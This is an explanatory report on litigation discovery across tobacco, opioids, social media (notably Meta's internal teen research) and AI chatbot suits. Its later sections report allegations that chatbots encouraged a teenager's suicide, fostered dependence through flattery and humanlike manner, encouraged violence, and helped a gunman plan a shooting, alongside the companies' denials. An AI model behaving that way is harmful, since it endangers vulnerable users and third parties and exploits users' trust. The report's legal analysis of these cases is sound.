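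Reuters counts 245,000 overdose deaths in the 12 years between the sealing and the leak. Many of these people died from heroin or illegal fentanyl, and nobody knows how much doctors would have changed their prescribing if the records had been public, so the figure does not measure the deaths that secrecy caused. Regulators knew some of the information, because Purdue's lawyers had told the FDA in a 2004 letter that the company would keep promoting twelve-hour dosing for reasons that included "competitive advantage". But doctors and patients could not see the complaints and test results that the courts had sealed.

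### The federal record of every pill

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) runs a database called ARCOS, which tracks controlled drugs from the manufacturer to the pharmacy. By law, companies must report their transactions to it. Each company could see only its own reports, while the DEA could see everyone's.

From late 2017, Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland managed a large federal multidistrict litigation against opioid makers, distributors and pharmacies. About 1,300 local governments and tribes had joined by the time of the appeal over the DEA's ARCOS database, which their lawyers had subpoenaed. The DEA objected that disclosure would harm its investigations, but Polster ordered it to produce data for 2006 to 2014, first for six states and then for the whole country. The plaintiffs used the data to find companies they had not known to sue, and to drop others they had sued by mistake.

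The protective order allowed the plaintiffs to use the data only for the litigation and for law enforcement. But many of the plaintiffs were counties, which are subject to public records laws. The *Washington Post* and HD Media, which owns a West Virginia newspaper, asked three of the counties for their copies. Polster refused to allow the release. In a ruling quoted by Courthouse News, he wrote that discovery is "a private process" meant to help the parties prepare for trial and, in this case, to settle.

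In June 2019, the Sixth Circuit appeals court overturned Judge Polster's ban on disclosing the DEA's data (*In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, 2019). When Polster ordered the DEA to produce the data, he had found that figures more than three years old posed no real threat to investigations or competition. The appeals judges called it "bizarre" that he later accepted both objections. They suspected that he wanted to use the threat of publicity to push the companies to settle, which would have been an improper reason for secrecy. He could still protect particular entries connected to open investigations, but he could not ban disclosure altogether.

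The newspapers could cite the results of an earlier, smaller release of ARCOS data. HD Media had obtained some of the data for West Virginia from the state's attorney general, and its reporting won a Pulitzer Prize and helped prompt a congressional investigation. One pharmacy in a town of 406 people had received nearly 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone between 2006 and 2012, about 32,000 per resident. The figures the DEA already published could not have shown this because they gave only the weight of drugs sent to broad postal areas.

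Polster lifted the order for data up to the end of 2012, and in July 2019 the public learned that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in seven years. Annual shipments had grown from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion, according to CNN's *Newly released data shows flow of billions of pain pills* (2019). McKesson, Walgreens and Cardinal Health distributed about half of the total. Two generic drug companies, SpecGx and Actavis, made more than two-thirds of the pills, while Purdue made only 3.3 percent. Pill counts understate Purdue's role, because OxyContin pills often contained far more oxycodone than others, but the data still showed that companies that had received much less attention played a central role.

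Later releases extended the record. KFF Health News' *What Does An Opioid Crisis Look Like* (2020) reported a total of more than 100 billion pills for 2006 to 2014. In 2023 the plaintiffs' lawyers released data for another five years, covering 45 billion more pills. Rich and Ovalle (2023), in *Overdoses soared even as prescription pain pills plunged*, found that annual shipments peaked in 2011 and had fallen by nearly 45 percent, to about 7.1 billion pills, by 2019.

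### Purdue's emails, McKinsey and the opioid archive

Shipment records show where the pills went but not what executives were thinking. More evidence of their thinking became public in early 2019, when Massachusetts judge Janet Sanders refused to keep hundreds of redactions in the state's complaint against Purdue. The complaint quoted emails among executives and board members and cited a 2012 internal analysis, which acknowledged that stronger pills "very likely" carried a higher risk of overdose. Massachusetts alleged that Purdue was trying to increase prescriptions for those doses anyway, which Purdue denied. The analysis itself stayed under seal.

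The cases against Purdue also exposed the work of the consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised the company on how to sell more OxyContin. In 2020, papers filed in Purdue's bankruptcy showed that McKinsey consultants had suggested paying Purdue's customers a rebate for overdoses attributed to pills they had sold. In 2021, McKinsey agreed to pay most of the states about $573 million and to make its opioid documents public. Much of the bankruptcy file was secret. Purdue's creditors were seeking hundreds of thousands of pages that the company and its owners, the Sackler family, had withheld, but the creditors' motions were heavily redacted, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Three news organizations went to court for access.

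The University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University run the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, which is modeled on the tobacco collection and holds millions of documents. Purdue's $7.4 billion settlement requires the public release of more than 30 million further documents. A bankruptcy judge approved the plan in November 2025.

### Who persisted, and how long it took

The tobacco archives opened 44 years after the first suit. In the opioid litigation, the leak came 15 years after West Virginia's complaint, the release of the shipment data came after 18 years, and the approval of the plan to open Purdue's files came after 24. The opioid plaintiffs had the tobacco settlements as a precedent, and public interest lawyers cited the tobacco archives when they asked Polster to make disclosure part of any settlement.

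Discovery uncovered most of the company documents in both industries, but it seldom made them public by itself. Brown & Williamson's papers and Purdue's sealed records first reached the public through leaks. Congress published the tobacco documents that had lost their privilege, and the settlements made the rest public. The ARCOS data came from a government agency and became public because two news companies appealed.

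The DEA had the ARCOS shipment data all along, so in that case the lawsuit gave new information to the public and local governments rather than to the regulator. It let the public and local governments see what the agency had known and judge how it had responded. Some of the plaintiffs blamed weak enforcement for part of the epidemic.

Money only partly explains which plaintiffs persisted. Individual smokers' lawyers ran out of it, while Minnesota, which had a large law firm and an insurer on its side, could keep going. But West Virginia, also a state with a strong case, accepted $10 million and left the evidence sealed. Its former chief deputy attorney general told Reuters that the state had agreed to secrecy to get the documents without a long court fight, and that this was "very much routine". Minnesota's lawyers had built their whole case around getting the documents, and they rejected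 the industry's offer of only the old ones.

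## What did the social media lawsuits reveal about the companies' own research?

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), leaked thousands of screenshots of the company's internal presentations and emails. They included surveys in which teenagers said that Instagram, which the company owns, made them feel worse about themselves. The lawsuits since then have revealed an experiment that Meta halted, several studies done after the leak, and a much fuller record of what managers and lawyers did with the results. They have revealed less about research at TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

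### From the leak to the settlement

Families began suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, which owns YouTube, in 2022, and school districts followed in early 2023. State attorneys general investigated Meta, and 29 states sued it together in federal court in October 2023. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland manages the federal multidistrict litigation, and a California coordinated proceeding in Los Angeles holds more than 3,300 suits, mostly by individuals. The companies argued that Section 230 protected them, but enough claims about product design survived for discovery to go ahead.

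The companies then asked for summary judgment. To defeat that request, the plaintiffs had to show the judge evidence that a jury ought to hear. On November 21, 2025, lawyers for six school districts presented such evidence in a 235-page brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Most of what the public knows about the newer research comes from this brief.

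Juries began to hear the cases in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a young woman who said that addiction to social media had made her depressed and anxious. It ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, according to Reuters' *What's the latest in the trials* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and failing to protect children. In August, the New Mexico judge added $567 million and ordered safety measures, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Tennessee's trial against Meta opened in Nashville in late July and was still under way in mid-August, when it was expected to end in early September, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

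The states' federal trial opened in Oakland on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Meta for eight years, testified that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had not told the truth when he denied putting profits over safety. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) also reports that Meta's lawyer told the jury the company had tried to address the risks to teenagers and had not deceived the public. On August 26, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories.

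News outlets reported a $17 billion settlement, but Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that only $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* that the payments run over ten years. The guaranteed amount equals about 22 days of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion.

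Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to restrict teenagers' access at night, cap their daily use, hide like counts from them by default and offer them a chronological feed. Within a year it must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy. If its rivals accept similar rules, the night and daily limits become stricter.

An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of attorneys general, will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are not otherwise binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. This arrangement mainly informs the attorneys general, unlike the tobacco settlements, which opened the companies' files to everyone.

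The settlement does not end the suits by individuals and school districts. More than 1,000 districts were suing in August. The companies settled the first district case, from Breathitt County in Kentucky, for $27 million before it could go to trial in June. A second individual trial in Los Angeles, planned for July, did not go ahead because the plaintiff settled with three of the companies and dropped his claims against Meta. Three more California test cases were due in the autumn, and TikTok had tentatively agreed to settle its part of them. Meta has said it will appeal in New Mexico, and both Meta and Google have said they will appeal the Los Angeles verdict.

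### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment with the survey company Nielsen, under the code name Project Mercury. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. They would track both groups through surveys, app logs and phone data. One internal document described the study as one of the company's first attempts to measure Facebook's causal effects, and another described its design as much better than that of outside research.

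The project did not get beyond pilot tests. Slides from September 2020 reported that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against others). The school districts' brief describes the project without specifying how many people took part, how much they improved, or whether the pilots had a comparison group.

Meta then ended the work, saying that bad press about the company had biased the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, its head of global policy, asked whether it was really possible to claim that the effect was "all due to media conditioning/perception". A staff member wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept bad results to itself and they leaked.

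After the brief became public, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study was flawed. In posts that LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes, he wrote that it had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He said the researchers had designed the pilot to overcome such expectations, and when it failed, Meta did not continue the study. Stone added that published experiments had found the same effect.

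A common objection to research on social media is that heavy users may be more depressed because depressed people spend more time online, even if that time does them no harm. An experiment of this kind chooses at random who stops, so that objection can't explain why the people who stopped feel better than the people who didn't. But participants know whether they have stopped, and someone who has read for years that Facebook is harmful may feel better after quitting, or say they do, because they expect to.

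Stone's explanation is therefore possible, but the result he describes doesn't prove it. If only the participants who already thought Facebook was bad for them improved, they may have improved because they expected to. They may also have been right that Facebook was bad for them, since the people it upsets most have probably noticed.

The pilot is also limited because a week is short and the finding concerns Facebook, while most of the public argument is about teenagers on Instagram. Someone who quits alone may also miss out on things they wouldn't miss if their friends quit too. Academic experiments have some of the same problems. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and a colleague, cites an average improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation when people cut their use for a sustained period. Both writers argue that social media harms children.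 Researchers are still trying to find out how widely such results hold. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* describes plans for a global trial, following pilots with 894 people in three countries.

Project Mercury's pilot could not have settled the question, but it was a good reason to run a better study. Meta had the logs, phone data and money to do so, but it stopped the research instead.

The school districts' lawyers also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if greater use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. The company answered "No" to both. The pilot tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook and, as the lawyers describe it, did not single out teenage girls, so it does not flatly contradict those answers. But an honest answer would at least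 have mentioned Meta's 2019 study in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression.

### Surveys of teenagers and clinicians

Haidt and his colleague have used leaked documents and court filings to catalogue 31 internal Meta studies from 2018 to 2024. The table lists the main ones that the school districts' lawyers cite, except Project Mercury.

| Year | Design | Main result | How it became public |
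|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Survey of 30,000 Instagram users in May, repeated in October | Teenagers had significantly more bad experiences than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas | 2021 leak |
| 2019 | Survey of 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves | 2021 leak |
| 2022 | Survey and interviews with more than 1,000 mental health clinicians | 85 percent of the American clinicians thought social media could be addictive | Lawsuits |
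| 2023 | 4,000 American teenagers, followed over a school year | Early results: 37 percent often used Instagram without meaning to or noticing, and 28 percent had trouble controlling their use | Lawsuits |
| 2023 | Survey of 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries | Nearly 40 percent of young people reported inattentive use of Instagram, and 20 percent reported low control | Lawsuits |

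Nearly all of these results are people's opinions about what social media does to them or to their patients. They are useful evidence of what Meta had heard, but weaker evidence of what social media causes. The clinicians, for example, mostly see people who are already unwell.

Some of the percentages are also easy to misread because they apply only to a subset of teenagers. In the survey of 2,503 teenagers, 6 percent of those who had wanted to kill themselves said that the feeling started on Instagram. If 200 of the teenagers had felt that way, 6 percent would be 12 people. The best-known finding from the leak, that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls, applied to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, a small percentage can still represent many teenagers.

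Meta's records of what people did on its apps avoid some of these problems. One analysis found that 43.3 percent of teenagers opened Instagram at least once a week between midnight and 4 a.m. Among those with problematic late-night use, two-thirds started a session from a notification. That figure is more useful to a regulator than another survey about feelings, because it points to a feature the company could switch off at night. The 2026 settlement limits nighttime notifications.

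In the 2023 study of American teenagers, parental supervision was not associated with how well the teenagers controlled their use. This result was inconvenient for Meta, which has often pointed to its parental tools as a protection. It doesn't prove that supervision is useless, since parents may supervise most closely when a child is already struggling.

### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

There is less evidence about the other companies than about Meta. The school districts' lawyers spent about 12 pages on what Meta knew about harm, compared with 7 for TikTok, 6 for Snap and 3 for YouTube. Reuters also found the allegations against Meta's rivals less detailed, in a report Insurance Journal published as *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

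The most specific disclosure about TikTok is more about influence than research. After TikTok sponsored the National PTA, an association of parents and teachers, TikTok officials wrote that the PTA would "do whatever we want going forward in the fall". Employees at several of the companies compared their products to hard drugs, sometimes apparently as a joke, according to POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms*. Google replied that the suits are based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it describes as a streaming service, not a social network.

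One explanation is that Meta had more research to find. It employed many psychologists and other researchers with doctorates, and they wrote up their work. The lawyers accuse Snap of "willful blindness", meaning it avoided learning about harm. If they are right, a company that studied its product less has less to fear from discovery. But finding few documents could also mean that the plaintiffs searched less thoroughly or that there was less harm to find.

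### What the lawyers wrote and what the documents show

Lawyers wrote the November 2025 brief to win their case. It quotes a few words at a time from hundreds of exhibits, which almost nobody outside the case could read when the brief appeared. Stone called the quotations cherry-picked. Meta opposed the exhibits' release, though Stone said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

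The lawyers' wording is sometimes stronger than the evidence they cite. For example, they refer to Meta's "in-house addiction specialists", but the two people were data scientists. One had a doctorate in economics, and the other had a doctorate in neuroscience and had once taught a university course on addiction. Even so, the neuroscientist wrote that it seemed clear that "some of our users are addicted to our products", and compared the products' rewards, which keep people returning, to those of slot machines.

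An early version of the Reuters story, published by KSL as *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, said that staff had assured Clegg that Project Mercury's conclusions were valid, but the brief quotes Clegg himself questioning the company's reason for dismissing them. The later version attributes the defense of the study to an unnamed staff member and leaves Clegg out.

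More of the documents became public as the cases moved toward trial. In one, quoted by Egypt Independent, Facebook researchers hypothesized that certain features build habits people may not want. They wrote that these habits "could be fueling the subjective, colloquial experiences of feeling ‘addicted’ to Facebook". This is more cautious than the lawyers' claim that Meta knew its products were addictive, but it shows that researchers raised the problem inside the company.

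Jurors in Los Angeles saw internal records about Meta's efforts to attract young users (Dinzeo, 2026, *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative*). In Oakland, the states' lawyers showed the jury a document that said relying on users to opt in to safety tools had been "ineffective" at reducing "PU", apparently short for problematic use. The day before Meta settled, Judge Gonzalez Rogers incredulously asked a Meta director how the person in charge of these tools could not know whether their adoption rate was at its highest ever (MLex, 2026). A trial lets the other side test a document through this kind of questioning, which a brief cannot do.

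### The notes about Jonathan Haidt

In October 2026, two months after the states settled, another set of Meta documents became public in the federal proceeding. *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Meta had claimed privilege because its lawyers took part in the correspondence, but the judge rejected the claim. O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, had already argued that technology companies were copying the tobacco industry's approach to science.

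The documents include minutes of a meeting on March 8, 2023, about a blog post by Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation*, published the next year, influenced restrictions on children's use of social media in several countries. The minutes record the goal of someone named Curtiss, apparently Curtiss Cobb, then Meta's vice-president of research: "how do we get the academic community to disavow Haidt". They also mention a "whisper strategy". According to the Guardian's report, which Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026) reproduces, it is unclear whether Meta acted on these ideas.

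Several researchers who disagree with Haidt say they knew nothing about Meta's discussions of how to get academics to disavow him. One Meta executive hoped to get "Gellman" to write a critical article, presumably meaning the statistician Andrew Gelman, who says Meta never contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticized Haidt's book, also says Meta never approached her. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, found no direct reference to Odgers in the meeting notes, but a newspaper article had already made her criticism look suspicious. As boyd (2026) complains in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, people now doubt the sincerity of scholars who reached their views independently. The notes are evidence of what Meta's staff wanted and have no bearing on whether Haidt is right.

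Other documents in the same set show that Meta staff discussed proposing a study of social media and young people to the National Academies of Sciences, which advises the US government. They hoped to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore", and planned to turn to another group if they could not influence the work enough. The documents also show that Meta's researchers complained that lawyers were blocking studies of young people's mental health. One researcher asked whether the legal department would approve a study limited to positive outcomes.

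### How much was new after 2021

Haugen's leak had already made the best-known surveys public, including the finding about girls' body image. Harvard researchers had extracted 70 distinct recommendations from the studies in her disclosure to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)*. One of the projects they examined, Project Daisy, tested hiding like counts to reduce teenagers' anxiety. The settlement made hidden counts the default for teenagers seven years after Meta began that work.

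The lawsuits added only modestly to the scientific evidence on how much social media harms young people. Project Mercury was new, but too few details have been published to show how large the effect was, and its result resembled those of outside experiments. The studies from 2022 and 2023 are larger or more detailed than some of the leaked ones, but they are mostly surveys.

The lawsuits added much more about the company's conduct. After the leak, Meta published the slides with annotations that played down their conclusions, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the researchers agreed. Discovery produced the researchers' private messages, in which one complained that the company was "throwing us under the bus". Lawyers could also question the researchers under oath. One, who wrote the survey of 2,503 teenagers, testified that its sample was as representative as the team could manage,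 and objected to Meta's suggestion that some of the findings were speculation.

The leak probably made this discovery easier. From 2021, plaintiffs' lawyers knew that Meta had a large research program, and they knew the names and research questions of some of the studies, so they could request the related files. Smokers' lawyers had to wait decades for a similar guide to the tobacco companies' research.

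## Which lawsuits get as far as discovery?

A lawsuit over a technology is most likely to reach discovery when someone has already been physically injured, the complaint blames the product's design, and public evidence suggests that the company knew of the danger. Only one claim has to survive the motion to dismiss for the suit to proceed to discovery. In the Oakland man's suit over his stroke, a judge could reject the claim that Tarn's chatbot is a defective product but keep the claim that Tarn was careless, and Tarn would still have to hand over most of the same test results.

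A motion to dismiss does not automatically stop discovery in federal court. The lawyers must meet to plan discovery before it begins, and Tarn can ask the judge to pause it until the motion is decided. Some judges agree more readily than others, but a pause is more likely when discovery would be expensive and the motion could end the whole case. California's state courts don't automatically pause discovery for an ordinary motion of this kind either.

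Securities fraud suits are the main exception because, under the 1995 law that Stancil cites, discovery stops while a motion to dismiss is pending, unless the plaintiff needs particular material to preserve evidence or avoid unfair harm. The complaint must also give specific facts that strongly suggest an intent to deceive, or something close to it. An investor who thinks an AI developer lied about its safety tests therefore needs good evidence of the lie before discovery can provide any internal documents.

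Many of the other barriers came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In October 2024 she sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the claims. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia's statement to a Senate subcommittee, includes the text of the ruling. The parties later settled.

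### Arbitration, jurisdiction and standing

Tarn would probably begin with its terms of use. Many online services require their users to take disputes to arbitration, a private process that usually involves much less discovery than a lawsuit. Tarn would have to show that the man agreed to the terms and that they cover his claim. If it succeeds, the lawsuit stops. If it fails, it can appeal immediately, and the trial court must pause the case in the meantime under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Coinbase v. Bielski*. An arbitration clause can therefore delay discovery for months even if the company loses the appeal.

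Arbitration clauses are harder to enforce against children, who can generally back out of contracts, and against people who never used the product. Garcia disavowed any contract her son had made. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

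The court also needs jurisdiction over each defendant. In general, the defendant must be based in the state, or the claim must be connected to something the defendant did there. This requirement seldom protects a company that sells a chatbot nationwide, but it may protect executives who live elsewhere. Character Technologies' founders argued that the Florida court lacked jurisdiction over them. In response, Conway gave Garcia 90 days of discovery on that question and let the founders raise it again afterward.

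Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and their estates sued OpenAI separately, his in federal court and hers in state court. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss his estate's case, *Lyons*, or pause it while the state case went ahead, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning that the state case might not settle the federal one, because the chatbot might encourage violence toward others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse. The law firm Hagens Berman, in its timeline of the case, also quotes his remark that federal courts often handle negligence and product liability questions about new technology. Seeborg did not decide whether the claims were valid.

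A plaintiff in federal court must also have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A stroke or the death of a child plainly qualifies as an injury. The requirement mainly blocks people who fear a harm that has not yet happened. Companies normally challenge standing in the same motion to dismiss that raises most of the defenses below, so if the judge pauses discovery, a single pause covers all the issues in that motion.

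### Enough facts to be plausible

Until 2007, federal judges generally let a complaint proceed if the plaintiff could conceivably prove facts that would justify a remedy. The Supreme Court made the test stricter in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust case, and confirmed in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that the new test applied to all federal civil suits. The judge now sets aside bare conclusions, such as "the company knew its chatbot was dangerous", and assumes that the remaining factual claims are true. Those claims must make it plausible, not merely possible, that the defendant is liable.

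This is a problem for the Oakland man, because he can't quote a memo he has never seen. Garcia had more information. She alleged that internal Google reports had revealed defects in LaMDA, the language model she said Character.AI was built on, and that several Google employees had studied the dangers. Conway ruled that these allegations, if true, could support the conclusion that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

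xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had less success when it accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and the judge did not allow another attempt. Both rulings turned partly on what a company knew, and Garcia could point to specific reports. Published research, leaks and former employees can therefore determine whether a plaintiff ever gets to see the rest of a company's files.

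Claims of fraud need more detail, including who made each false statement, where and when. Garcia met this standard for her deceptive-practices claim partly by identifying chatbots with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". In California's state courts, which do not use the plausibility test, a plaintiff must allege facts supporting every part of a claim, but the judge does not consider how likely those facts are to be true. This may be one reason many of the suits against OpenAI are in state court.

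### How the social media plaintiffs got past Section 230

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a stranger's Instagram post persuades a girl to starve herself, her parents generally can't sue Meta for carrying the post. To use this defense, a company has to show that it runs an online service, that the claim would treat it as a publisher, and that the content came from somebody else.

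The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore based their claims on features that the companies had built themselves. They had a precedent in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. A federal appeals court let the case continue because Snap could have changed the filter without altering or monitoring what users posted.

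In November 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied this reasoning to the social media cases one feature at a time. She allowed claims over weak age checks and parental controls, obstacles to deleting an account, and filters that change a person's appearance. But she held that Section 230 barred product claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms and the practice of recommending children's accounts to adults, because changing those features would have changed how the companies published users' content. She also held that the First Amendment barred a claim about the timing of notifications that the companies wrote themselves.

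These losses covered some of the features that critics consider most addictive, but the surviving claims still gave the plaintiffs access to Meta's research on teenagers, including its studies of compulsive use.

In the California coordinated proceeding, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims in October 2023 but let individual users sue for negligence, and the Los Angeles jury found negligence in March 2026. But in November 2026 a state appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought in her court, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. By then, other districts with similar claims in the federal proceeding had completed discovery and filed the brief that revealed Project Mercury.

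Judges continue to reject Section 230 defenses in cases about design. In a tentative ruling in February 2026, a California judge said TikTok should face the state's claims over its addictive features (Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026)).

AI developers have a weaker argument under Section 230 because a chatbot composes its own answers. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports legal experts' view that the statute does not apply to AI. That may be too simple, since a developer has a better argument when its chatbot repeats a passage from someone else's website than when it invents medical advice. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230.

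### Speech, products, duty and causation

A company that invokes the First Amendment must show that the lawsuit would restrict protected speech. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' words. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' words were speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a decision left to a language model still expresses a human choice.

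Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks this is plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), he argues that stringing words together is speech. The free-speech group FIRE complains in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave only a cursory analysis of a defense that has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. Their criticism is strong for the chatbot's words, but less convincing for design choices such as omitting age checks, which a company can change without removing any particular message.

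FIRE points out that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Character Technologies had to answer the complaint within three weeks, and the case could move into discovery before the constitutional question was resolved. In California's state courts, a company can file a special motion against a lawsuit that targets speech on public issues, which automatically pauses discovery.

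The parties next disputed whether Character.AI was a product. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, so a reader can't bring a product liability claim over the plot of a novel. Conway allowed Garcia's product claims only where they concerned the app's design. The design flaws Garcia alleged included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

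Goldman calls the line between design and content illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This is a fair objection to the claim about human mannerisms, because those consist largely of words, but age checks are easier to separate from the conversation. OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability*. If a court agrees, the strict product liability claims fail, but a negligence claim can continue and lead to discovery.

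A plaintiff claiming negligence must show that the company had a duty of care. Garcia argued that the defendants had a special relationship with her son because they controlled the app, but she cited no authority for this. Conway instead found a duty because Florida law imposes one on anyone whose conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk, and the complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers.

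Garcia did lose her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, such a claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must be directed at the plaintiff or happen in her presence. The chatbots' messages went to her son, and she did not know about them at the time.

Causation usually matters more after discovery because it depends heavily on facts. In the Raine case, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the chatbot (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). A judge can't evaluate these arguments without the full chat history and evidence about how ChatGPT was supposed to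 respond. Even with discovery, tracing one answer from a language model to a particular design flaw may be difficult.

### The suits against OpenAI

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy placed 12 California suits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, in a coordinated proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Most of the plaintiffs who requested coordination allege that ChatGPT's flattery, memory and humanlike manner made users dependent on it. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and the bank representing Soelberg's mother's estate opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) barred discovery motions and paused challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over, but the lawyers still had to negotiate over existing discovery requests. Coordination can therefore delay discovery at first, though it later saves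 the plaintiffs money.

The litigation has grown since then. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the coordinated proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October, following Florida's suit in June. In December, families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026).

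A case over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raises a harder question about duty, because a user of ChatGPT committed the killings. A victim's widow says the chatbot helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

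Much depends on how broadly the judge defines the risk. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, the widow could argue that OpenAI only had to foresee that people might use ChatGPT to plan violence, even though OpenAI may well be right that nobody there foresaw this particular attack. Conway's ruling does not bind the judge in this case. It would matter a great deal if OpenAI's systems had flagged the gunman's conversations, and the widow may need discovery to find out.

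The table lists early rulings in suits involving AI developers. The last two are business disputes, but they show how the same barriers work.

| Date | Case | Ruling | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Most claims survived; the judge dismissed the emotional distress claim and the claims against Google's parent, Alphabet | Could move into discovery |
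| February 2026 | *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | Judge coordinated 12 suits | Paused until a coordination judge took over |
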